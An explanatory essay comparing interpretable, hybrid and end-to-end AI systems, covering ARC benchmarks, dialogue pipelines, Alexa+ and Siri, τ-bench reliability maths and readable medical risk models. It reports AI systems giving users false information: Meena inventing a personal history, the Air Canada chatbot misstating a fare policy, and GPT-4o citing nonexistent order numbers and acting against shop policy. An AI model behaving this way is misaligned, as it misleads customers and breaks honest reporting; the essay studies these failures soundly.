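In 2020, Marcus cited the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, among other hybrids, as a sign of progress. Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019) built it to answer questions about pictures and tested it mainly on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders.

The system uses one network to find the objects in the picture and represent each as a list of numbers. A second network translates the question into a short program. For "How many cubes are behind the sphere?", the program would find the sphere, find the objects behind it, keep the cubes, and count them. Ordinary code then runs the program, and a person can follow which objects it selects at each step.

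To decide whether an object $o$ is a cube, the system compares the object with a learned description of "cube":

$$P(\text{cube})=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\langle \text{ShapeOf}(o),\,v_{\text{cube}}\rangle-\gamma}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $\text{ShapeOf}(o)$ is the network's representation of the object's shape, $v_{\text{cube}}$ is the learned description, and the angle brackets denote their similarity. $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are constants, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. Because each step passes on probabilities instead of a firm yes or no, training can use errors in the final answer to correct the object representations, and nobody has to label the objects as cubes or spheres.

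The hybrid answered 98.9% of the CLEVR questions correctly, no better than the best opaque network. But with a tenth of the training images, it still scored 98.9%, while the rival networks and their variants scored between 51% and 68%. After training on simple questions about scenes with few objects, it scored 98.8% on a mixture that included complex questions and crowded scenes, compared with 91.9% for the strongest rival.

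The hybrid needed less data partly because Mao and colleagues supplied some of the knowledge. They trained the object finder on 4,000 CLEVR images with boxes drawn around the objects. They also wrote the list of operations and the code that carries them out, so the system never had to learn how to count or filter. This worked because they knew in advance what questions people could ask about a CLEVR scene. On real photographs, the hybrid did only about as well as the opaque networks.

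The hybrid translated questions into programs with more than 99.9% accuracy, and the code that ran the programs was deterministic. Most of the 1.1% of answers that were wrong must therefore have come from errors in the network that perceived the objects, which is the part that people cannot read.

### SCAN with 22 examples

Researchers built several hybrids specifically for SCAN and trained them on more than 15,000 of its commands. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) instead tested code-davinci-002, a general-purpose OpenAI language model. They put examples in its prompt but did not train it on SCAN.

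Their method has two stages. The model first splits a command into easier pieces, guided by eight worked examples. For "look around right thrice and walk twice", the pieces are "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". The model then translates the pieces in order, guided by 14 more examples and its own earlier answers. On the commands with long action sequences, it scored 99.7%, with 13 mistakes. The hybrids scored at most 0.3 points higher and used roughly 700 times as many SCAN examples.

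The comparison favors the language model in some ways. OpenAI had already trained it on an enormous amount of text and code. Zhou and colleagues chose the 14 examples to cover the meaning of every SCAN command. This is feasible because a grammar of only 20 rules generates all the commands, as *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) notes. To save space, the model also wrote its answers in a shorthand that a script expanded, although the model could expand them almost perfectly itself when shown how.

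The two-stage procedure was essential. Without the splitting stage, the model scored 16.2%, even with the same 14 translation examples and a request to reason step by step. That low score makes it unlikely that the model had simply memorized SCAN. It also means that people supplied part of the structure in the prompt. The quality of the network mattered too, since an earlier version scored only 60.7% with the full procedure.

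Zhou and colleagues showed that a general network can apply rules of combination to much longer cases than its examples. They did not show that it could work out the rules from example commands, as Lake and Baroni had asked their networks to do. Even so, the result removed the main practical reason to build a special hybrid for this kind of task.

The same team found a remaining weakness when they asked the model to join the last letters of the words in a list. With the two-stage method, it was right 94% of the time for lists of four words but only 74% for lists of twelve. If mistakes on different words are independent, the model got about 1.5% to 2.5% of the words wrong, so longer lists were more likely to contain a mistake. A few lines of code would do the task correctly for a list of any length. Marcus had this kind of difference in mind when he asked for operations over variables.

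### ARC and the case for program search

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, shared many of Marcus's doubts. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence if a developer can produce the skill with unlimited training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new tasks, and published a set of puzzles called ARC to do so. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after some transformation. The solver has to work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid.

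Chollet suggested that a solver might search for a program. Someone would first write a small language of grid operations, such as "rotate" or "fill the enclosed area". The computer would then look for the shortest program $p$ that reproduces all the examples,

$$\min_p\ \text{length}(p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad p(x_i)=y_i\ \text{for every example } i,$$

where $x_i$ is a grid before the change and $y_i$ is the grid after it. Such a program could be short enough for a person to read and check. The difficulty is the number of candidates. With 100 operations there are already $100^5$, or ten billion, sequences of five, so the search needs good guesses about where to look.

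For a few years the results supported Chollet. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles by searching over hand-written operations. Then language models that reason at length before answering caught up, and in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a version of the original test. The organizers, now a foundation called ARC Prize, moved on to a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning contest score on that set rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

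Program search continued, but with language models proposing the programs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry in which copies of a language model write and test transformation programs, and another step inspects and revises the results. The entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Frieder credited many design and training choices together, so we can't tell from the score how much writing programs contributed.

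A purely symbolic solver gives some idea of what the search can do without a network. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) built one whose reasoning people can read in full. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with the best neural entry of 2025, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. The solver is cheap, and combining it with a network helped, but it is far behind the 87% scored by a language model that writes its own programs. These figures come from different sets of puzzles, but the gap between 13% and 87% is too large for that to explain.

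### Two ways to score the same model

The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to find out the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize tests models in two setups. The standard setup allows a like-for-like comparison between developers, and a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup uses features of each developer's own system to also carry over the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long histories.

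The choice makes a large difference. The first row of this table comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, and the later results come from Faisal's report.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | no score reported |

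The adapted scores are more relevant to the capability claim, because the adapter supplies memory but no knowledge of the games, so the model still has to discover the rules. Under the standard setup, everything a model carries forward is in notes that people can inspect. When GPT-6 Astra could also keep reasoning that outsiders cannot see, its score at the same maximum effort rose from 62.7% to 98.6%. This gap is only a loose measure of how much limiting models to readable memory lowers scores, because the adapter also changes how much the model remembers.

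ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, with logical rules for how things work and its own shorthand for tracking the current state. In one game it recorded the level, the orientation of a hub and the lengths of several mechanisms. GPT-2 had failed to keep this kind of record for the clothes and the frogs. Marcus, who had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, called the result "*extraordinarily* vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

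Marcus has a point about what such tasks need. A model that tracks the state of a game and plans with explicit rules is doing roughly what he said GPT-2 could not do. But he also expected that people would have to build in the machinery for this, and the evidence mostly goes against that. Zhou and colleagues had to show their model how to break up a command, but four years later Astra devised its own notation for games that nobody had explained to it. In an interview with Communications of the ACM some time after 2022, Marcus doubted that even combining language models with classical reasoning would be enough to produce a system that observes something and builds a structured account of how it works.

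Marcus's strong version of the capability claim therefore looks wrong. Some doubt remains because, as Marcus complained, outsiders know little about how Astra works, and OpenAI might have designed in more structure than it has disclosed. The result also does not show that scale alone was enough, since companies now train models in several ways besides predicting text.

### Passing tests and being reliable

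Marcus has long held that a system can pass tests and still be unreliable, a point he developed in the Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). His phone had found an old, unlabeled photograph of a rabbit, and it did no harm if it sometimes missed one. In radiology or driving, however, a single error can kill someone. He described a Tesla in self-driving mode that failed to recognize a person holding a stop sign in the middle of the road, so the driver had to take over. GPT-3 wrote fluently, but when he and a colleague described someone adding a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, the model continued the story with the person drinking the mixture and dying.

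Marcus doubted that scale would fix this. He did not regard better word prediction as comprehension, and he pointed out that the scaling laws were only observed trends, which might stop. He cited research suggesting that larger models were improving less on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and a Google paper that found them more fluent but no more trustworthy. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he wrote that he would raise the same concerns again.

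One of Marcus's examples now looks weaker. In a 2021 contest to play NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map each time, a symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one. Marcus suspected that neural networks do poorly when every situation is new. ARC-AGI-3 also puts players in new situations, without giving them the rules or the goal, but GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of its levels.

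Other evidence from 2026 supports Marcus. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was puzzled by the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but did badly on simple puzzle games. This looks like what Marcus called "pointillistic" intelligence in 2020, which works in many cases but fails in others that seem similar. OpenAI explained that the official setup discarded the model's reasoning between moves. After OpenAI changed two settings, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

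OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and it makes the low scores a poor measure of what the model could do. It is less reassuring for someone who has to depend on a model, because a change in the surrounding software that most users would never notice turned success into failure. The table above shows that much stronger models are still sensitive to it. An organization would have to test the complete system it plans to use, and retest it whenever the software changed.

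A perfect score would not settle the matter either. If a system passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95% confidence, since $(1-3/n)^n\approx 0.05$). Passing 300 tests in a row is therefore compatible with failing once in every 100 cases. Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. The test cases would also have to resemble those in actual use. The Tesla failed because its case did not resemble the ones it had trained on.

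The successes also come mostly from tasks with checkable answers. In ARC-AGI-2, a program can be checked by whether it reproduces the example grids. In ARC-AGI-3, the game shows when a level is complete. Faisal reports that ARC Prize also pointed to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's model Claude, and others can verify a proof. Marcus expected Astra to do best on such problems and to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks, and he called its robustness "THE key question".

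The ARC results do not resolve that question, so the trust claim is still open, although the capability claim is mostly settled. Low enough failure rates on open-ended work would answer Marcus's objection, and his remedy should have to pass the same test. The Concept Learner was accurate and easy to follow on scenes of colored blocks, but it had no clear advantage on photographs, where a system must handle things its designers did not list in advance.

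## Conversation: from hand-built pipelines to single trained models

Customer service systems and voice assistants have the same difficulty the Concept Learner had with photographs. Designers can list in advance the tasks people will bring, such as booking a table or returning a lamp, but not all the ways people will ask for them. Around 2018, the standard solution was a pipeline of separate modules that passed readable records to one another. *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* (Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) divides the pipeline into four modules: language understanding, state tracking, policy and reply generation.

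### A restaurant booking, step by step

Suppose a user writes, "I need a cheap Japanese restaurant in the center. What's the phone number?"

| Module | What it does | Record that an engineer can read |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | Picks out what the user wants and the details | User gives: food = Japanese, price = cheap, area = center. User asks for: phone |
| State tracking | Combines this with everything the user said earlier | All constraints so far, and a note that the user is still waiting for the phone number |
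| Policy | Looks in the database and chooses the next action | Two matches. Action: offer the first one and give its number |
| Reply generation | Puts the action into words | The finished sentence |

The user then asks for a table for four on Friday at seven. The understanding module records the new details, and the tracker adds them to the old ones. The policy now has all the details required for a booking, so it calls the booking program, which returns a reference number to include in the reply.

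If the user ends up with a table for seven at four o'clock, an engineer can read the records in order, find the module that swapped the numbers, fix it, and rerun saved conversations to check the fix. A hand-written policy can also guarantee some behavior. If its code requires a recorded "yes" from the user before booking, no phrasing can make it skip that step, although the understanding module might record a "yes" that the user never gave. That module was often a neural network, so engineers could read its output but not see how it produced it.

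The alternative was an *end-to-end* system, a single network that takes in the conversation so far and writes the reply. *Joint System-Wise Optimization for Pipeline Goal-Oriented Dialog System* (2021) acknowledged that such systems were simple and performed well, but noted that they were less interpretable and worked on improving the pipeline. The tracker's record was also a small, explicit version of the updatable internal model that Marcus thought GPT-2 would always lack.

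Pipelines took a lot of work to build because people had to define every type of request and detail, and label thousands of conversations with the correct record at each step. Mistakes also passed from one module to the next. If each of the four modules handles 97% of its inputs correctly and their mistakes are independent, the pipeline handles only about 89% of turns correctly.

### Meena and Mitsuku

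In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues at Google (2020) tested whether open conversation, where there is no task to complete, required hand-designed parts, or whether a network could converse well if they just made it bigger and gave it more data. Their chatbot, Meena, had 2.6 billion parameters and learned to predict replies from 40 billion words of public social media conversations. They compared it with other chatbots, including Mitsuku, which was hand-written and a five-time winner of the Loebner Prize, a contest for human-like chatbots.

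Raters judged whether each reply made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific to that conversation. If someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but would fit many other conversations. A chatbot's score was the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific. Adiwardana and colleagues showed why both judgments were needed by testing a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". On a fixed set of prompts, raters found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot. None of the program's replies were specific, so its average was 35%, compared with 51% for DialoGPT.

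In the main test, people chatted with each system for 14 to 28 turns about anything they liked. People talking to one another averaged 86%, the full version of Meena 79%, and Mitsuku 56%. DialoGPT scored 48%, so end-to-end training alone was not enough to beat hand-written rules.

Versions of Meena that predicted text better tended to give replies that people rated more highly. The measure of prediction was perplexity, $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the average loss per token. Meena's best perplexity, 10.2, is the uncertainty of choosing among about ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in ratings between versions. Scaling laws forecast loss, so the link between lower loss and higher ratings gave them some practical meaning for conversation. Adiwardana and colleagues did not know whether the trend would continue at lower perplexities.

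Five points of Meena's 79% came from a hand-written rule that discarded candidate replies if they repeated an earlier turn. The basic version scored 72%, and better settings for choosing words raised this to 74% before the rule was added. About a third of conversations with the basic version repeated earlier turns near the end. In one of them, Meena kept answering that it would love to go to Japan, even when the user asked whether it was lying.

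The comparison with Mitsuku has weaknesses. Adiwardana and colleagues used Mitsuku's free web version, not the one that had competed for the prize, and greetings and goodbyes took up a good part of the short conversations. But the 23-point gap is probably too large for these weaknesses to explain.

The ratings are a weaker measure of truth. Raters were supposed to mark factual errors as not making sense, but they had only common sense to go on, and the fixed prompts were mostly small talk. When asked why it liked the ocean, Meena produced one candidate reply about having moved to Hawaii a year earlier and studying marine biology in college. The reply is sensible and specific, but made up. That does little harm in small talk, but a booking agent that invents a reservation is useless.

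### Booking tasks and GPT-2

Pipelines were still well ahead on booking tasks in early 2020. Takanobu and colleagues compared 16 systems on MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,400 written conversations in which people look for things such as restaurants, trains and attractions. A simulated user pursued 1,000 goals with each system. A conversation succeeded if, within 20 turns, the system supplied all the information the user wanted and any place it offered met all the user's constraints.

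| System | Success on all goals | Success on goals that combine three subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Best pipeline | 80.9% | 69% |
| The same, with a learned policy | 54.1% | 21% |
| The same, with a neural reply generator | 43.0% | 13% |
| Best end-to-end network | 48.5% | 12% |

The best pipeline used a pretrained network to understand the user, hand-written rules to track the state of the conversation and choose actions, and sentences retrieved from the collection as replies. Replacing the retrieved sentences with a neural generator nearly halved the success rate, even though the generator scored better on similarity to human-written sentences when Takanobu and colleagues tested that module alone.

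The simulator might have favored the pipeline, since it was built from the same collection of conversations and could easily interpret sentences taken from that collection. So Takanobu and colleagues also hired 100 people to talk to five of the systems. The best pipeline succeeded 62% of the time and the best end-to-end network 23%. With samples of about 100, the standard error on each figure is between four and five points, so chance cannot explain the 39-point gap. Both systems did much worse with people than with the simulator, because people phrased things in ways the collection did not contain.

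Takanobu and colleagues attributed the pipeline's lead mainly to its training labels, which gave the correct record at each step. That explanation does not require separate modules, because a single network can learn from the same labels. Using such labels, Ham, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-2 in *End-to-End Neural Pipeline for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems using GPT-2* to write the state, then the system's next action, and then the reply, as one stretch of text. Ordinary code used the written state to search the database. Their system came first in the human evaluation at DSTC8, the eighth round of a regular contest for dialogue systems, with a success rate of 68%. A system based on GPT-2 also performed best in the next round, according to *Joint System-Wise Optimization*.

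The 68% and the pipeline's 62% come from different evaluations, so the difference between them means little. Still, Ham's system won the contest, which shows that the pipeline's large lead over end-to-end networks did not last once researchers started from a pretrained language model. The system also kept some readable records despite having no separate modules, so an engineer could still see that it had written down seven people instead of four. But the engineer could no longer repair one module and leave the others alone, and the network's reply could contradict the action it had just written.

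### Rebuilding Alexa and Siri

The voice assistants of the 2010s recognized a limited set of intents, such as "set an alarm", and ran hand-built code for each. People even wrote Alexa's jokes and its answers to marriage proposals. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users could compare these assistants with a chatbot that could discuss almost anything, and Amazon and Apple rebuilt their assistants around large language models.

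Amazon introduced Alexa+ in February 2025 and described it as rebuilt from the ground up. A language model handles the conversation and can call a series of outside services, for example to book lunch and then text the details to a friend. A routing system picks a model for each request to balance accuracy against speed. Amazon also organized the services into "experts", its term for groups of systems, programming interfaces and instructions for particular kinds of task.

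Amazon replaced the pipeline's understanding module and much of its policy, but kept explicit code for carrying out actions. An engineer can check which service Alexa+ called and with what details, but it is much harder to find out why the model chose that service. Amazon acknowledged that language models can be unpredictable, often give different answers to the same question and sometimes hallucinate, stating false or invented things. It considered this tolerable in some conversations but not when a model controls devices in someone's home or answers questions about the news, so it built systems to ground the answers in outside information.

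Apple tried to keep more of its old design. In June 2024 it announced a Siri that would find things in a user's messages and email and act on them through other apps, but it did not deliver these features on schedule. Willison (2025), in *14th March 2025*, quoted a report by the journalist Mark Gurman that a Siri executive had told an internal meeting the features worked properly only "up to two-thirds to 80% of the time".

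Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, gave a public explanation that June, which Ulanoff (2025) reported in *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence*. Apple had been developing two versions of Siri's architecture. The first worked well enough to show in 2024, but after months of improvements, its limitations still kept it below the quality customers expected, so Apple moved to the second, a "deeper end-to-end architecture". Federighi denied that this meant starting over, saying that the first version was roughly half of the second and that Apple was extending the new design across all of Siri.

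Federighi was more specific with Apple's staff, telling them that Apple had "initially wanted to do a hybrid architecture" but had realized that this approach would not reach its standard, according to AppleInsider's *All hands on deck*. Apple apparently had difficulty joining everyday functions, such as setting alarms, to a large language model. It finally released the conversational Siri with iOS 27 on September 14, 2026 (Pandey, 2026, *iOS 27 arrives with a smarter Siri and fixes you’ll actually notice*).

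Apple's experience is evidence against hybrids in which old hand-built functions and a new language model share the work of understanding requests, but it is weaker evidence against hybrids in general. Apple published no comparison of the two versions, and a company explaining a delay has reasons to describe its new design favorably. An end-to-end Siri also still has to act through ordinary programs, because generating text does not by itself set an alarm.

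### The Air Canada chatbot

Critics of language models often cite a case of a chatbot giving a customer false information. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It answered that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Air Canada did not give the discount after a trip, and the answer linked to a page that said so. Moffatt bought two tickets for $1,630.36 in total, applied within the 90 days, and did not get a refund.

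A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled for Moffatt in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot, which Rivers took to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. He also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

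However, the case is poor evidence about language models. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* quotes an Air Canada spokesperson as saying that the company had developed the chatbot before generative AI became available. The tribunal heard no evidence about how the chatbot worked. If it was a conventional chatbot of that period, its false answer was probably a sentence someone at the company had written or approved.

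That would make the case a warning about readable systems as well. An engineer could have found the wrong sentence by reading the script, but apparently nobody did until a customer complained. Readability probably did make the error easier to fix. An Air Canada representative admitted that the words were misleading and said the company had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Correcting a stored answer only requires rewriting the sentence, whereas a correction to a language model's instructions may work in most conversations and still fail in some.

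### τ-bench and repeated success

An organization that uses an agent for customer service needs to know how often it will make such mistakes. Sierra, a company that sells customer service agents, developed a test for this, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). The agent has a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a written policy to follow. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The test has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline.

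In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. The shop's rules allow either the return or the exchange, but not both, and the customer prefers whichever saves more money. The agent has to work out both amounts, tell the customer, and then return the bottle. A program checks whether the final database is exactly right and whether the agent's messages contained the two amounts, \$54.04 and \$41.64. The rest of the wording can vary. This scoring is objective but a bit lenient, because an agent that broke the policy by processing the return without asking the customer to confirm it could still pass.

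The usual score is the share of attempts that succeed. Yao and colleagues added a stricter one called *pass^k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at the same task. If an agent makes $n$ attempts at a task and succeeds in $c$ of them, the estimate for that task is

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain no failure. For example, with six successes in eight attempts and $k=2$, the estimate is $15/28$, or about 54%. Averaging over the tasks gives pass^k. Programmers commonly use a much more forgiving measure, pass@k, the chance that *at least one* of $k$ attempts succeeds. That makes sense for writing code, when a test can pick out the attempt that worked. A customer whose flight the agent has wrongly canceled gets no benefit from the seven attempts that would have gone well.

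If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is

$$0.9^8\approx 0.43.$$

More often than not, it will fail at least once. At an 80% success rate, the upper end of the reported range for the delayed Siri features, the chance that it never fails is about 17%.

The best model in the original test was OpenAI's GPT-4o. It succeeded in 61% of attempts on the shop tasks and 35% on the airline tasks, and its pass^8 for the shop was just under 25%. That is far higher than the calculation above would suggest, since $0.61^8$ is only about 2%, because tasks vary in difficulty. An agent that always solves some tasks and never solves others has a pass^8 equal to its ordinary score, while an agent with the same chance on every task has the lowest pass^8 possible for its ordinary score. GPT-4o was between these extremes.

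If such an agent's failures are concentrated in particular kinds of request, a company using it can find those kinds by testing and send those customers to a person. If the failures are scattered at random over all requests, testing will show how often the agent fails but not which requests it will fail on.

Yao and colleagues also examined 36 shop conversations in which GPT-4o failed. In 55% of them, it entered a wrong detail in the database or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In another 25% it made the wrong decision under the shop's rules, and in 19% it dealt with only part of a request. GPT-4o used nonexistent customer, product, order or item numbers about once every two tasks. The older GPT-3.5 did so about twice per task.

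Without the written policy in the agent's instructions, GPT-4o's success rate on the shop tasks fell by only 4.4 points, so most of its successes there had come from common sense rather than from following the rules. On the airline tasks, where the baggage and refund rules are more arbitrary, the rate fell from about 33% to 11%. The policy helped with these tasks, but even with it GPT-4o failed about two thirds of the time.

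These results describe the models of 2024, and scores have risen a lot since. A successor, τ²-bench, added technical support for telecom customers, in which the customer also has to take actions, such as changing a setting on a phone (*MUA-RL*, 2025). OpenAI reported in December 2025 that its GPT-5.2 model solved 98.7% of these telecom tasks and 82% of the shop tasks. Pass^8 cannot be higher than the average or lower than its eighth power. For telecom it must therefore be between 90% and 98.7%, which is good. For the shop it could be anywhere from 20% to 82%, so even a fairly high average doesn't show how consistent the agent is.

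Simulated customers are also easier to deal with than real ones in some respects. Real customers often make ambiguous requests, but Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that only one outcome was correct, and rewrote ambiguous instructions. A newer test, *T1-Bench* (2026), covers more kinds of service and longer sequences of searching, booking, changing and canceling, but it too relies on a language model to play the customer.

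### Scripts around a language model

τ-bench itself contains a partial remedy for broken rules. Some of the shop's rules are only in the written policy, and the agent may forget them. Others are in the code of the tools. If the agent tries to exchange an item that the shop has not yet delivered, the tool refuses and returns an error. The agent cannot break that rule, however badly it reasons.

Companies that sell tools for building business agents have moved more of the conversation into this kind of code. Rasa, whose earlier software followed the pipeline design, developed a system called CALM in which a language model translates the conversation into short commands, such as "start a money transfer" or "set the amount to 50". Ordinary code then carries out the steps developers have written for a transfer. In 2025 Salesforce added a scripting language to Agentforce, its platform for business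 agents, so that developers can set some steps in advance and leave others to the model.

This restores much of what the old pipeline offered. An engineer can read the commands and the script, and guarantee that the agent will check a customer's identity before it moves any money. The language model removes the pipeline's worst limitation because it can understand requests in wording that nobody predicted. In one τ-bench failure, a customer wanted to exchange several items, but the shop's policy allowed only one exchange per order. GPT-4o exchanged one item immediately and then couldn't exchange the rest. A script that collects the full list before calling the exchange tool would have prevented this.

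A script does not help when the model misunderstands the request and issues the wrong command. It also controls what an agent does more easily than what it tells people. In some of the τ-bench failures, the agent gave the customer a wrong price, and the customer might then cancel or exchange something because of it. Even if every change to the database followed the rules, the customer would still have been misled, much as Moffatt was. A company can prevent this for some facts by having code insert them into the reply, as the old reply generators did, but someone has to decide in advance which facts to handle this way.

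The return of scripts supports a limited version of the trust claim. Businesses want explicit control over steps where a mistake costs money, even when a language model would usually get them right. The scripts' return doesn't support the stronger view that trustworthy conversation needs an entirely readable system, because the part of these products that interprets customers' requests is more opaque than it was in 2018. The products also don't show how much the scripts improve reliability. To measure that, someone would have to compare the same model's pass^k with and without a script on the same tasks, including some requests that the script's writers had not foreseen.

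## What was adopted in medicine, credit and the law

Hospitals, lenders and courts make high-stakes decisions, so they and their regulators had the strongest reasons to insist on interpretable models. In 2018, Rudin proposed two rules for such decisions. The stricter rule would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require any organization that introduces a black box to report how accurately interpretable models do the same task.

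### Mirai and AsymMirai

Mirai is a neural network that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years from a screening mammogram. Its developers trained it on mammograms from 56,786 patients, and it outperforms the standard clinical risk formulas. A screening produces four pictures, two angles of each breast. One network extracts features from each picture, then a transformer combines the features into five risk scores, one for each time span, and the doctor sees only those scores.

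Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, investigated what Mirai relied on. When they paired images of one breast with their mirror images, so that the left and right sides matched perfectly, Mirai predicted low risk even if the images showed a lesion that needed attention. Its predictions evidently depended heavily on differences between the two breasts.

They built a simpler model around those differences. AsymMirai keeps the design of Mirai's first network but drops the transformer. For each angle, it compares the features of the left and right breasts at matching locations and finds the small window where they differ most. If $d_1(w)$ and $d_2(w)$ are the differences in window $w$ for the two angles, the risk score is

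$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\max_w d_1(w)+\max_w d_2(w)\right).$$

The software can draw the chosen window on the mammogram as a red box covering 1/25 of the picture. The score comes only from that window, so the box accurately shows what the model used, which a post hoc heat map may not. But AsymMirai is only partly interpretable. A doctor can see where the breasts differ most, but an opaque network produces the features used to measure that difference.

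Donnelly and colleagues compared the models on 41,988 screenings of 16,314 patients from Emory University's collection. Fewer patients had follow-up long enough to test the later prediction horizons. The accuracy figures are AUCs, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a woman who will develop cancer than to one who will not.

| Horizon | Patients | Mirai | AsymMirai |
|---|---|---|---|
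| 1 year | 16,314 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 2 years | 10,523 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 3 years | 8,408 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 4 years | 6,807 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 5 years | 5,419 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Donnelly and colleagues called this a slight reduction and noted that the confidence intervals overlapped. However, both models scored the same patients, and a test that accounts for this found a significant difference at every horizon. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, so AsymMirai's advantage over guessing at five years was about a quarter smaller than Mirai's. The one-year figures are the least meaningful because some of those cancers may already have been present.

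The true loss from making the model readable could be larger than measured, because AsymMirai had the advantage of training on other patients from the same Emory collection, while Mirai was developed elsewhere. It could also be smaller, because AsymMirai is one simple design and a better readable model might lose less. At five years, the loss was greater for African American patients (0.07, from 0.68 to 0.61) than for white patients (0.04, from 0.74 to 0.70). Both models did worse for African American patients, and Donnelly and colleagues blamed this on the data used to train Mirai's first network, in which these patients were badly underrepresented.

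In return, the red box helps radiologists spot some mistakes. One woman got a moderate risk score because one image didn't show her breast implant, and another got a high score because of poor positioning. A radiologist who sees the box on an implant or a badly aligned edge can disregard the score. Mirai correctly ranked the first woman as low risk but also misjudged the second, and it gave only a score, with no indication of the cause.

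A second, less certain benefit is that AsymMirai's three-year AUC rose to 0.92 when its box stayed in nearly the same place from one screening to the next. That figure comes from 183 patients, and only five patients in the whole group with stable boxes developed cancer. Most of the others showed little change between screenings and were at very low risk.

In a press release from RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the study, Donnelly suggested that such predictions could affect how often women receive mammograms. Regulators have not limited such predictions to readable models. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized Clairity Breast, a deep-learning product that predicts five-year breast cancer risk from mammograms.

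### 2HELPS2B, a score for seizure risk

Some critically ill patients have seizures without visible signs. Hospitals detect these by recording the brain's electrical activity with an electroencephalogram (EEG), but continuous recording is expensive, so doctors must decide whom to monitor and for how long. Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, built a scoring system called 2HELPS2B to help with this decision. The table gives the whole model in simplified language.

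| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief runs of rhythmic discharges | 2 |
| Repeating discharges or slow rhythmic waves on one side, or independent repeating discharges on both | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than two per second | 1 |
| Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of a pattern | 1 |
| An earlier seizure | 1 |

The predicted risk for a total of $s$ points matches the formula

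$$P(\text{seizure})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,3-s}},$$

which gives 5% for 0 points, 12% for 1, 27% for 2, 50% for 3 and 73% for 4. A patient with an earlier seizure and one-sided discharges that repeat three times a second has 3 points, and so an even chance of a seizure.

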